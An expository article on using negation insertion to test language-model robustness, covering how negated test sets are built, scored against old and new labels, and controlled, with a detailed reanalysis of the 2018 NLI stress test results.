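# Negation insertion and keyword frequency as tests of language model robustness

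## What negation insertion is and the two ways a model can fail

Negation insertion tests whether a language model takes proper account of words such as "not". A researcher adds a negation word, or a short clause containing one, to a text, leaves the rest unchanged, and compares the model's answers before and after. For example, a reader of "It's the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" will say that the reviewer liked the film. With "not" added, as in "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", the reader will say that the reviewer didn't like it, or at best might have. The version with "not" is the original, which Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) quote in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*. It comes from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, where it is labelled "negative".

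The test also works on pairs of sentences. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) pairs the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" with the hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent." Anyone who accepts the premise has to accept the hypothesis, but has to reject it if the hypothesis is changed to "The country's history has not been turbulent." The premise already contains "no" and still means that the history was turbulent, so a rule that only looked for negation words would get the original pair wrong.

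People find negated questions easy, but models, including recent ones, often get them wrong. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer ("Madrid") to the negated one in 37 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model.

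### Classifiers, fine-tuning and inference

Much of the research concerns text classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories, called labels. For film reviews, the labels might be "positive" and "negative". The model computes a score for each label and outputs the one with the higher score. It learns to do this from examples that are already correctly labeled, which is called supervised learning (US National Institute of Standards and Technology [NIST], 2025).

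Since the late 2010s, most text classifiers have started from a pre-trained language model. In pre-training, a neural network learns general patterns from a vast amount of unlabelled text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned partly by predicting words that had been blanked out. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of labelled examples for one task. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) fine-tuned four pre-trained models separately on each of five tasks, using 8,544 film reviews to train for sentiment. Pre-training exposes a model to "not" in many kinds of sentence, but fine-tuning largely determines which words count towards which label, and it does so using only the examples of "not" in the small labelled set. Users of today's large language models mostly skip fine-tuning and type a question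 for the model to answer. A tester can insert "not" into those questions too.

The turbulent-country pair is an example of natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is false, and "neutral" if the premise doesn't settle the matter. With the same premise, the hypothesis "The country has a large army" would be neutral. Most of this research uses two NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, for which crowdworkers read premises and wrote hypotheses to fit the three labels.

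### "Not" as an adversarial perturbation

Research on negation insertion takes much of its vocabulary from work on adversarial examples. NIST defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The modification is called the adversarial perturbation. In a photograph, it can be a change to the pixels too faint for a viewer to notice. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that text has no equivalent, because anyone who compares two different strings of words can see the difference.

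Morris and colleagues instead define a successful adversarial example as follows. Let F be the model and x an input that F classifies correctly. An altered input x′ succeeds if it achieves the attacker's goal, usually a wrong label, and satisfies every constraint C₁ … Cₙ that suits the attacker's situation. They sort the constraints into four kinds and illustrate each with a version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it. The right-hand column below adds whether an inserted "not" satisfies each kind.

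| Constraint | An edit that breaks it | Inserting "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" | Usually breaks it |
| Grammatical | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" | Easily meets it |
| Small | The same line with a rash of typos and digits for letters | Meets it |
| Unsuspicious | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" | Usually meets it, though an added clause can look odd |

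An edit that meets all four can be tiny. One BERT classifier correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films".

Negations are easy to insert grammatically. In English, "not" goes after the auxiliary verb, and if a sentence has no auxiliary, a simple rule adds one. Moradi and Samwald's program, for example, turns "likes" into "does not like". Naik and colleagues, who append whole clauses, checked 100 of their automatically generated examples and found two ungrammatical, both for reasons unrelated to the added clause. Negation is also common. Hossain and colleagues cite a count in which between 22.6 and 29.9 percent of sentences in online reviews, conversations and books contain some form of it.

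Synonym attacks are meant to preserve a text's meaning, but they sometimes change it. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well two well-known synonym attacks had preserved meaning. The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70, both below the passing score of 4. One edit changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one. When the researchers tightened the constraints to match human judgement, one attack's success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20 percent.

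Adding "not" to the main verb deliberately changes a sentence's meaning. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) warns that an adversarial example for sentiment analysis or reading comprehension must leave the "should-be" output unchanged. If the correct answer changes too, a model that changes its answer may be right. By that standard, the negated gangster-film sentence is a different review, not an adversarial example.

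### When the correct answer changes

A change of meaning does not always change the label, though, and the label determines whether the model has made a mistake. Morris and colleagues mention that if the task is to tell Early Modern English from Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the label but keeps the meaning. Negation can do the reverse, changing the meaning but keeping the label. Moradi and Samwald worked with TREC, a dataset of more than 6,000 questions with 50 labels for the type of question. One of them is "What planet is known as the 'red' planet?" Adding "not" after "is" makes every planet except Mars a correct answer, but the question still asks for a planet. A classifier that sorts questions by type should therefore output the same label, while a system that answers questions should give a different answer.

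So the same insertion can be label-preserving or label-changing, depending on the task. It is label-preserving if the original correct answer is still correct afterward, and label-changing if it alters the meaning so that a different answer becomes correct. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, made this distinction for edits in general, calling the two kinds "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change". In their example of added negation, a customer's "I want some coffee" becomes "I don't want some coffee", after which a dialogue system "should do anything but bring some coffee". Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a similar distinction into CheckList, their toolkit for testing language software. An invariance test applies an edit that should leave the prediction unchanged, and a directional test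 applies one that should move it in a known direction.

In NLI, the easiest way to insert a negation without changing the label is to add a tautology. Naik and colleagues change the hypothesis about the turbulent country to "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true." The added clause is always true, so the premise still entails the hypothesis.

Whether a negation affects the correct answer depends on the task. Hossain and colleagues took negations already present in standard datasets and checked whether removing each one would change the correct answer. Removal made no difference for 45.1 percent of the negations in CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and for 63 percent in the film reviews of SST-2. The figure was 97.4 percent for QQP, where the task is to spot duplicate questions, and 97.7 percent for QNLI, where the task is to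 judge whether a text answers a question. One film review, for example, opens with "Even if you don't think" Kissinger guiltier than other statesmen and ends with "great fun to watch"; the review is positive with or without the "don't". According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), older NLI datasets contain few negations, and often one can be deleted without affecting the label.

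These shares describe negations that writers used naturally, sometimes in a side clause. Testers usually add "not" to the main verb, where it is more likely to reverse the verdict, so 63 percent should not be read as the share of insertions in film reviews that are harmless.

People therefore have to check the labels, at least when the "not" goes on a verb. Moradi and Samwald had three annotators read the negated sentences, correct any labels the insertion had changed, and remove sentences that no longer made sense or had no suitable label. This took about a minute per sentence. They also asked 20 people to judge edited sentences. The old label still fitted 39 percent of them, 12 percent made sense but needed a new label, and 49 percent no longer made sense. These figures combine negation with word deletion, synonym replacement and scrambled word order, and the scrambling and deletion probably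 produced much of the nonsense. The figures are still reason enough to distrust a negated test set that nobody has read.

### Over-reaction and under-reaction

Over-reaction means that the model changes its answer because a negation word is present, although the correct answer has not changed. "This aircraft is not private" expresses no opinion, and neither does the same sentence without "not". Ribeiro and colleagues ran sentences of this kind through the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which failed to return "neutral" for 40.4, 39.6 and 74.2 percent of them. On short neutral sentences without a negation, the same services failed in 0, 7.6 and 4.8 percent of cases, so the "not" very likely caused most of the failures. The researchers' own fine-tuned models, BERT and RoBERTa (a successor to BERT with more pre-training), failed on 98.4 and 95.4 percent of the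 negated sentences, but this is weak evidence about negation because they also failed on 94.6 and 81.8 percent of the plain neutral ones. The researchers had trained both models on SST-2, which has no neutral label, and counted a middling probability of "positive" as neutral.

Under-reaction is the opposite error, in which the model keeps its answer even though the negation has made it wrong. For CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues generated "I didn't love the food" and many similar sentences from a template with slots for the negation, a positive verb and a thing. A model under-reacts if it labels this sentence positive, as it would label "I love the food". Google's service failed on 76.4 percent of CheckList's simple negation sentences. Some of these failures may not strictly be under-reactions, since an answer of "neutral" would also count as a failure.

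An NLI model can also make a mistake without either ignoring a negation or reacting to one it should have ignored. For example, it may respond to a negated hypothesis by changing its label from "entailment" to "neutral" when the right label is "contradiction".

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give definitions for image classifiers that carry over to text. Write f(x) for the model's label and O(x) for the correct one, which in practice means the label that people would give, and start from an input where the two agree. Let x′ be the input after a small edit. Then

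- over-reaction corresponds to f(x′) ≠ f(x) while O(x′) = O(x);
- under-reaction corresponds to f(x′) = f(x) while O(x′) ≠ O(x).

Most work on adversarial examples has dealt with models that overreact to changes that don't matter. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) drew attention to the opposite error, in which a model is insensitive to changes that do matter. Tramèr and colleagues then showed that reducing one type of error can increase the other. They took a model for reading handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed to output the correct digit for 87 percent of test images, however anyone altered the pixels within a set limit. They then altered images within that limit until people saw a different digit. The model agreed with the people on 60 percent of the images altered by a program and only 12 percent of those altered by hand. Its developers had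 trained it to ignore changes of that size, including those that turned a 3 into a 5.

A sentiment classifier that deleted every "not" from its input would never over-react to an inserted "not", but it would under-react to every one that should change the label. A good score on label-preserving insertions is therefore evidence that a model handles negation only if the model also does well on label-changing ones.

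### Attackers and testers

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a finished model to get a wrong classification. NIST describes the aim as changing the classification to one the attacker chooses. The attacker can try many edits on one text and needs only one that works. How strange the edited text can look depends on who else will read it. Tonni, Faustini and Dras give two examples in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*. A fake review has to fool both a filter and the site's visitors, and a phishing email has to get past the spam filter and still look plausible to its recipient.

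A tester wants to diagnose a model's weaknesses, and usually does so by applying one kind of edit to a whole set of sentences, whether or not the model gets them wrong, and reporting how often it fails. A clause like "and false is not true" would look too odd to use in a phishing email, but it works in a test because it doesn't change the correct label. Moradi and Samwald similarly argue that adversarial perturbations are worst cases that seldom occur in real use, and they present their own edits as a sample of the ordinary noise a system will encounter. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) criticizes most research for confusing the roles that altered text can play, including security and evaluation. Most work on negation insertion is evaluation, even when papers describe it as an attack, and a high failure rate doesn't by itself show that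 anyone could exploit the model.

Testers often want to find out whether a model relies on keywords, picking a label because certain words are present, with little use of sentence structure. Such a model would over-react to an added "not" if that word had mostly appeared under one label in its training data, and under-react if "love" or "great" was enough to determine the label regardless of the words before it.

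## How negated test sets are built and scored

Testing whether a model relies on keywords requires pairs of texts that differ in negation and, ideally, in nothing else. Researchers build these pairs in four main ways: they append a true clause that contains a negation, negate the verb by rule, fill in a template, or write matched pairs by hand or with a model.

### Building the pairs

Appending a true clause takes the least work. Naik and colleagues justify it with propositional logic. If a clause T is true in every possible situation, then "h and T" is true exactly when the hypothesis h is true. The premise therefore has the same relation to "h and T" as to h, whether it entails h, contradicts it or leaves it open. A program can add the same words in the same place to every pair in a dataset, and all the labels stay correct. But the clause makes the hypothesis longer and odder, and lowers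 the proportion of its words that also occur in the premise. Since the labels never change, this kind of test can only detect over-reaction to the added words.

Negating the verb can also detect under-reaction. Moradi and Samwald's program tags each word with its part of speech, finds a verb and applies a rule that fits the verb's form. It also makes negative verbs positive, so their "negation" scores cover removals as well as insertions.

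Yoon and colleagues use more elaborate rules. Their program looks for the verb that the answer depends on, so that it doesn't negate a verb in a subordinate clause. Some questions need an extra word before they can take "not". For example, "Who influenced the field of work of Vail Thorne?" becomes "Who did not influence the field of work of Vail Thorne?" In such cases the program also changes the original question to "Who did influence ...?" and then checks that the two versions differ only in the negation.

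Rules like these control the wording but not the meaning. Yoon and colleagues made four versions of each question, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", and had GPT-5.6 Luna screen them. It rejected 17.1 percent, nearly always because the negation did not seem to apply to the original question as a whole. Of the questions rejected for that reason, 84 percent contained "never". The word adds the idea of time, so "What is never the capital of India?" can be read as a question about all of history.

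With a template, the tester decides the label in advance. CheckList's software generates sentences such as "I didn't love the food" by filling a template's slots with every combination of the listed words. This controls both grammar and vocabulary. The sentences are all alike, though, and one unsuitable word in a list can spoil hundreds of them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that tests written from scratch take creativity and often have low coverage.

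In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used templates to write unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is". The matching positive prompt replaces "not" with "indeed", so both prompts have the same length and word order. They wrote 81 questions by hand, used GPT-4 to bring the total to 162, and put each into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts.

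People can also negate existing examples one at a time. In 2020, Hossain and colleagues took pairs from three NLI datasets (RTE, SNLI and MultiNLI) and added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. This produced 4,500 new pairs in which, according to *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), the negation is essential to the right answer. *ScoNe* (2023), which introduces another negation test, describes the new pairs as a remedy for the scarcity of important negations in standard datasets.

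Human authors can include negations that a rule for negating verbs would miss. In "Not the first time that they pulled that off", the "not" applies only to "the first time", so they did pull it off. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) presents a test devoted to such cases. Its annotators sorted every item by type of negation, construction and the edit that produced the hypothesis, so a tester can see which kinds a model gets wrong. Their agreement on these categories ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

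The score on a handmade set can also depend on where the "not" goes. Among the 4,500 pairs from *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, BERT was right on 55.6 percent of the RTE pairs with "not" in the premise and 40.2 percent of those with "not" in the hypothesis. On the SNLI pairs, it did better with "not" in the hypothesis (58.8 percent) than in the premise (32.6 percent).

### Scoring the answers

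Let A be the share of original items that a model gets right, and A′ the share of negated items that it gets right, using the labels that are correct after the insertion. Then

- absolute drop = A − A′, in percentage points;
- relative drop = (A − A′) / A.

A fall from 80 to 60 percent is an absolute drop of 20 points and a relative drop of 25 percent.

CheckList reports a failure rate instead:

- failure rate = number of failed test cases / number of test cases.

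What counts as a failure depends on the test. If each sentence has a known label, a failure is a wrong prediction, and the failure rate is 1 − A′. In an invariance test, a failure is any change of prediction, f(x′) ≠ f(x). The tester doesn't need to know the correct label, but a model that makes the same wrong prediction both times passes. In a directional test, a failure is a change in the wrong direction, usually by more than a set tolerance. When Ribeiro and colleagues added an insult to a tweet, for example, a model failed if its sentiment score rose by more than 0.1.

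Yoon and colleagues count only the questions that a model answered correctly before the negation:

- answer change rate = number of items with f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ f(x) / number of items with f(x) = y.

Here y is the correct answer to the plain question, and two answers count as the same if they have the same meaning. The measure makes sense only if the negation rules out the original answer. For one of their six sources, Yoon and colleagues therefore kept only questions with exactly one correct answer. Otherwise a model could get credit for switching to another correct answer to the plain question.

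The answer change rate has two weaknesses. First, models are scored on different questions, depending on which plain questions they answered correctly. Gemma 3-4B was right on 32.6 percent of the plain questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 54.3 percent. Second, a changed answer can still be wrong. A model that replied "banana" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" would have changed its answer, so Yoon and colleagues also measure how many changed answers are of the right type, such as a city. They don't check whether those answers are true.

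Sensitivity to negation can show that a model responds to "not" even when its final answer stays wrong. Zhou and colleagues compute it from logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before it converts them into probabilities. Let P₊ be the positive prompt and P₋ the negated one, with correct answers y₊ ("frog") and y₋ ("dog"). For either prompt P, let Δ(P) be the logit of y₋ minus the logit of y₊. Then

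- sensitivity = share of pairs with Δ(P₋) > Δ(P₊).

The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the formula tests whether "not" moved the odds towards "dog". Suppose a model makes "frog" a hundred times as likely as "dog" after the positive prompt, and twice as likely after the negated one. The model still wrongly answers "frog", but the pair counts towards sensitivity. Llama 3.1 had a sensitivity of 97.4 percent, although it gave the right answer the higher probability on only 50.5 percent of the negated prompts.

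If "not" moved the odds at random, sensitivity would be about 50 percent. To rule out chance, Zhou and colleagues replaced the two answers with random words and measured the average shift, 500 times for each model. This shift was never as large as with the real answers. High sensitivity is still a modest achievement, because a tiny shift in the right direction counts as much as a large one.

### Fixed edits and searches for the worst word

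All these scores describe an edit that the tester chose in advance. An attacker would look for the most damaging edit to each sentence. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, measure how well a classifier withstands such a search when it may replace only one word. Let S(x, w) be all the sentences that result from putting the word w in place of one word of x. Their measure is

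- ρ = share of pairs (x, w) for which f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x, w).

Here x runs over the training sentences the classifier labels correctly, y is x's label, and w runs over the classifier's whole vocabulary. A pair counts as safe only if w leaves the prediction unchanged in every position.

For BERT, ρ was 90.9 percent on news topics and 83.8 percent on film reviews, so most words can't flip most sentences. Yet Xu and colleagues' attack, which tries words known to flip many sentences, succeeded on 82.7 percent of the news items and 93.5 percent of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly. These figures are compatible because ρ is an average over words, using the worst position for each, while the attack also searches for the worst word. A fixed negation test searches for neither the worst position nor the worst word, so its failure rate can be far below an attacker's success rate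 on the same model. It also takes much less computing time than calculating ρ exactly, which took 197 hours on a graphics processor for the news data and 115 for the reviews.

ρ should not be read as a measure of how well a model handles negation. The new word replaces another instead of being inserted, and every flip counts as a failure, whatever the new sentence means. If "awful" replaced "good" in a film review and the classifier switched to "negative", it would be right, but ρ would go down.

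### Old labels and new labels

The same mistake is easy to make with negation. Suppose a model chooses between two labels, gets 90 of 100 original items right and ignores "not" completely. It will give the same answers after "not" is inserted. If the insertion reverses every correct label, only the 10 answers that were wrong are now right, so the model scores 10 percent against the new labels and 90 percent against the old ones.

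A tester who kept the old labels would find no drop at all and call the model robust. Now compare a model that also starts at 90 percent but reverses its answer whenever "not" reverses the meaning:

| Model | Score with new labels | Score with old labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores "not" | 10% | 90% |
| Reverses its answer at "not" | 90% | 10% |

With the old labels, the model that handles negation correctly appears to have lost 80 points.

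In practice, inserting negation usually changes only some of the labels. If a share q of them changes, equally often among the items the model had right and those it had wrong, the model that ignores "not" scores 90 − 80q percent against the new labels. If q is one tenth, it scores 82 percent, which looks like a mild weakness even though the model still ignores negation completely.

Testers can raise q by choosing suitable items. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) replaced words with their opposites to change the correct label. They excluded NLI pairs labelled "neutral", because these often stay neutral after the replacement, and used only question pairs that were originally duplicates. They warn that some replacements still don't change the part of the sentence that determines the label. For example, "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" still supports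 "we should have some outdoor activities" after "great" becomes "bad".

### Why drops on different datasets are not comparable

The share of labels that change and the chance level are two reasons why a drop of 8 points on one dataset and 80 on another may reflect the same behaviour. Of the negated NLI sets, RTE has two labels, so random guessing would get about 50 percent, while SNLI and MultiNLI have three, so it would get about 33 percent. BERT scored 52.7 percent on the negated RTE pairs, under 3 points above chance, and 44.8 percent on the negated SNLI pairs, more than 11 points above chance. If one label is more common than the others, a model can beat these chance levels by always choosing it.

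When starting accuracies differ, the choice of formula affects how drops in accuracy compare. Falls from 95 to 85 percent and from 60 to 50 percent are both absolute drops of 10 points. The relative drop is larger in the second case, about 17 percent against 11, but the number of errors triples in the first case and rises by only a quarter in the second.

Small samples make the scores noisy. Moradi and Samwald used 200 negated items per dataset, which gives a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way at a score of about 90 percent, so BERT's fall from 90.4 to 89.1 on their question-sorting task could easily be chance. The higher figure also comes from the full test set, not from the original versions of the same 200 items. To collect 200 usable items, the annotators checked 209 for one dataset and 295 for another, discarding 4 percent and 32 percent. Zhou and colleagues used 648 pairs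 drawn from 162 questions, so the wording repeats and the pairs carry less information than 648 unrelated pairs would.

Scores for different tasks may not be in the same units. Moradi and Samwald report accuracy for sentiment, and F1 for finding names in text and for question answering. F1 combines precision (the share of the items a model picks out that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct items that it picks out). For sentence similarity they report Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the model's ratings rise and fall with people's ratings. BERT's correlation fell from 82.5 to 68.5 (on a scale where 100 is perfect), but this doesn't mean it got another 14 percent of the pairs wrong, since a model that rated every pair one point too high would have the same correlation as before. Moradi and Samwald's ranking of tasks by the size of the drop is therefore questionable.

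### Control insertions

A model may also make errors because a sentence has become longer or stranger, whether or not it contains a negation. A control insertion tests for this by adding similar words without a negation. Naik and colleagues appended "and true is true" in a separate test of word overlap, and this phrase can serve as a control for "and false is not true". Their most accurate system fell from 74.2 percent to 47.2 percent with the control and to 39.5 percent with the negation. The control shows that 27 of the 34.7 points lost with the negation can be lost without any "not".

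The remaining 7.7 points are a rough estimate of the effect of negation. The estimate could be too high because the negated clause, unlike the control, contains "false" and is one word longer. "And false is false" would be a closer control. The estimate could also be too low, because the control had already brought the system within about 14 points of guessing, which left less room for a further fall.

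Label-changing tests also need a control, because a model that changed its answer whenever any adverb appeared would have a high answer change rate. Inserting "indeed" instead of the negation would reveal this, since the answer should then stay the same.

### Who checks the labels

A program can check that only one word has changed, but not whether people still understand the sentence as intended. Even a logically true clause may confuse readers. Naik and colleagues had people label examples from their two tests that use "true is true" clauses, and the labels matched the official ones in 91 percent of cases in one test and 85 percent in the other. They report no agreement figure for the clause with "not".

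Language models used in place of human checkers can miss bad labels. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested three models on pairs of sentences in which one is meant to be more acceptable than the other. On the English pairs, the models chose the same sentence as most human judges at least 93.7 percent of the time, more often than a panel of five people did. But where no more than half of the judges had supported the official label, the models caught 9 to 20 percent of the English pairs and a single person caught 47 percent, though there were only 19 such pairs. The gap was smaller among the 112 such pairs in Quebec French, where the models caught 38 to 46 percent and a single person caught 50 percent.

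The errors also raised the scores of the models under test. Some pairs had labels that people supported but that Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged as doubtful. Ten other language models scored 18.9 points lower on those pairs than on the ones Gemini accepted. Removing every pair Gemini flagged raised the ten models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of pairs at random, but hardly changed their ranking.

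Tang and Qu studied grammar in general, so the size of the effect may differ for negation. The concern still applies to Yoon and colleagues' test, because GPT-5.6 Luna screened the questions, judged the answers and was one of the eight models tested. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 240 questions, and their majority verdict on whether the negation covered the whole question matched Luna's in 84.6 percent of cases. Since most of the rejected questions contained "never", any bias in the questions with "not" is probably small.

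## Appending a true statement that contains "not"

Naik and colleagues got the idea for their negation test from the mistakes of the Nie–Bansal system, a 2017 neural network that was then the most accurate model of its type on MultiNLI. They sampled pairs that the model had got wrong, sorted them by likely cause, and attributed 13 percent of the errors to strong negation words such as "no" and "not". These words seemed to make the model answer "contradiction" when the right label was "entailment" or "neutral". For example, the premise "Enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway production of The Lion King dwindles" entails the hypothesis that the production "is no longer enthusiastically attended", but the model answered "contradiction".

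Sorting errors by eye can suggest that "no" misled the model but can't establish it, because the model might have made the same mistake without the negation. It also takes too long to repeat for every new model. Naik and colleagues wanted a test that a program could build and score.

### The clause and its control

Their program appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set. The set has nearly 10,000 pairs from the genres used in training ("matched") and about as many from other genres ("mismatched"). The added clause is always true, so the labels stay correct. A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction should get many of the entailed and neutral pairs wrong.

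A second test appends "and true is true" to the same hypotheses. Naik and colleagues call it the "word overlap" test because it is meant to lower the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Of the six words in "The country's history has been turbulent", four (67 percent) occur in the premise about the turbulent country, counting "country's" as "country". Appending "and true is true" lowers the share to 40 percent, and appending "and false is not true" lowers it to 36 percent. Because the two clauses reduce the overlap by almost the same amount, the word overlap test is a usable control for the negation test, despite the small differences in length and wording.

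People who labelled pairs with the control clause agreed with the official labels about as often as in the original MultiNLI. Readers probably understand the negated clause about as well, but nobody checked. It may be harder, because "false", "not" and "true" in a row take a moment to work out.

### How much accuracy the models lost

The first six rows below come from Naik and colleagues. Four are published systems from 2017, and the other two are simple baselines: a plain BiLSTM, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions, and a "bag of words" model, which adds up the words and ignores their order. The last three rows come from *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020), which reports results on the same test files for the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. All three are Transformers,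 networks in which every word can draw directly on every other word. Scores are the percentage of correct answers on the matched set, where guessing would give about 33%.

| Model | Original | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" | Extra loss with negated clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie–Bansal | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 7.7 |
| Gated-attention ensemble | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 5.9 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 4.2 |
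| InferSent | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 3.2 |
| Plain BiLSTM | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 5.6 |
| Bag of words | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 9.9 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 5.3 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 11.0 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 3.9 |

Every model lost a great deal with the negated clause. Naik and colleagues report an average fall of 23.4 points, which matches the average over all six of their rows; the four published systems alone fell by an average of 25.3. The Transformers scored higher than the older models in every column, and Aspillaga and colleagues describe them as more robust. But the Transformers finished higher because they had started higher, and their losses of 29 to 31 points were larger than those of any older model except Nie–Bansal.

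The control column shows that most of the fall occurs even without negation. RoBERTa lost 31 points with the negated clause and nearly 26 with the control clause, "and true is true". BERT lost 29 and about 25, and XLNet lost 29 and 18. The negated clause lowered the three models' scores by only about 5, 4 and 11 points more than the control did. Among the six older models, the control accounts for roughly three quarters of the average fall. Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that Transformers are fragile to attacks "that include strong negation words", but their figures show that the models are fragile to an irrelevant clause on the hypothesis, and that a "not" in the clause makes the fall somewhat larger.

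The choice of words, rather than "not" itself, might explain even these extra losses. Sampling noise can't, because with nearly 10,000 pairs each score has a margin of error of about 1 point. On the mismatched set, RoBERTa and XLNet again scored lower with the negated clause than with the control, by 3.8 and 9.4 points, while BERT scored 0.8 points higher.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) found the same ordering in *Adversarial NLI*, after training the three models on much more data, including about 163,000 pairs from a project in which people wrote hypotheses to fool earlier models. On the matched set, XLNet scored 59.9 percent with the negated clause and 68.7 with the control, and RoBERTa scored 62.2 and 67.4. BERT did better with the negated clause, scoring 64.9 percent against 61.6. A "not" in an irrelevant clause is unlikely to help a model, so something about "and true is true"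 must have disrupted BERT more than "and false is not true" did. If wording alone can shift a score by 3 points in one direction, it can probably do so in the other. The best evidence for a real effect of the negation is therefore XLNet's results, which show extra losses of 6 to 11 points across both studies and both sets.

### Do the models answer "contradiction"?

Accuracy on the negation test doesn't show whether a model treats "not" as a cue for contradiction, because it doesn't show which wrong answers the model gives. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "not" would score about a third, since each label makes up about a third of the pairs. A model that answers "neutral" whenever a hypothesis contains something odd would get about the same score without using "not" as a cue.

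Naik and colleagues therefore counted each type of error before and after the insertion. On the negation test, models did not mislabel more entailed or neutral pairs as "contradiction", but every model gave more false "neutral" answers. The researchers concluded that lower word overlap had a stronger effect than the negation. In their error analysis of ordinary pairs, they had also attributed 29 percent of errors to too much or too little word overlap, compared with 13 percent to negation.

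They give error counts for the control but not for the negation test. InferSent's false "neutral" answers rose from 34.7 to 86.3 percent of its errors, or from about 10 to 43 percent of all pairs, while its other errors fell from about 19 to 7 percent of pairs. The clause pushed InferSent towards "neutral" rather than making it err at random, and this even corrected some earlier mistakes. The Nie–Bansal system, whose errors had inspired the test, was an exception. Its false "neutral" answers rose from about 9 to 23 percent of pairs, and its other errors rose almost as much, from about 17 to 30 percent.

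Aspillaga and colleagues also report error types for the negation test. They write that BERT and XLNet "obtained 93% and 91%" of errors in which the model labelled an entailed pair "neutral", but they don't state what these are percentages of. The figures may be shares of the entailed pairs or of the errors on entailed pairs. On either reading, when these two models got an entailed pair wrong, they nearly always chose "neutral" over "contradiction". The figures can't be shares of all errors. BERT got 42.7 percent of the pairs wrong, and 93 percent of that is 39.7 percent of the pairs, but no label accounts for more than 35.4 percent of them. The same calculation rules out this reading for XLNet.

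The study reports the reverse for RoBERTa: in 85 percent of its errors, the model labelled a neutral pair "entailment". This is strange, because adding an unsupported clause should not make a hypothesis look better supported. The numerical codes for "neutral" and "entailment" may have been swapped for this model. A swap would also explain why, in the same study's test of reasoning about numbers, XLNet was best at entailed pairs and RoBERTa at neutral ones. This is a guess, but RoBERTa's figure is too odd to rely on much. With or without a swap, the figure also reflects confusion between "neutral" and "entailment", not a tendency to predict "contradiction".

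Most of the errors that the test caused in 2018 were not over-reactions to negation, but later descriptions of the test have often kept the original rationale. *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (2020), for example, explains that the word "not" may confuse the model into predicting contradiction. That is a fair account of why the test exists.

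### Why an irrelevant clause leads to "neutral"

Word overlap is part of the explanation, because appending a clause to a hypothesis lowers its overlap with the premise. Models were already known to tend to answer "entailment" when the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) divided pairs into seven groups by degree of overlap and found that BERT and RoBERTa also leaned away from "entailment" when few words overlapped. This second tendency covered a wider range of overlap than the first, which appeared only when every word matched.

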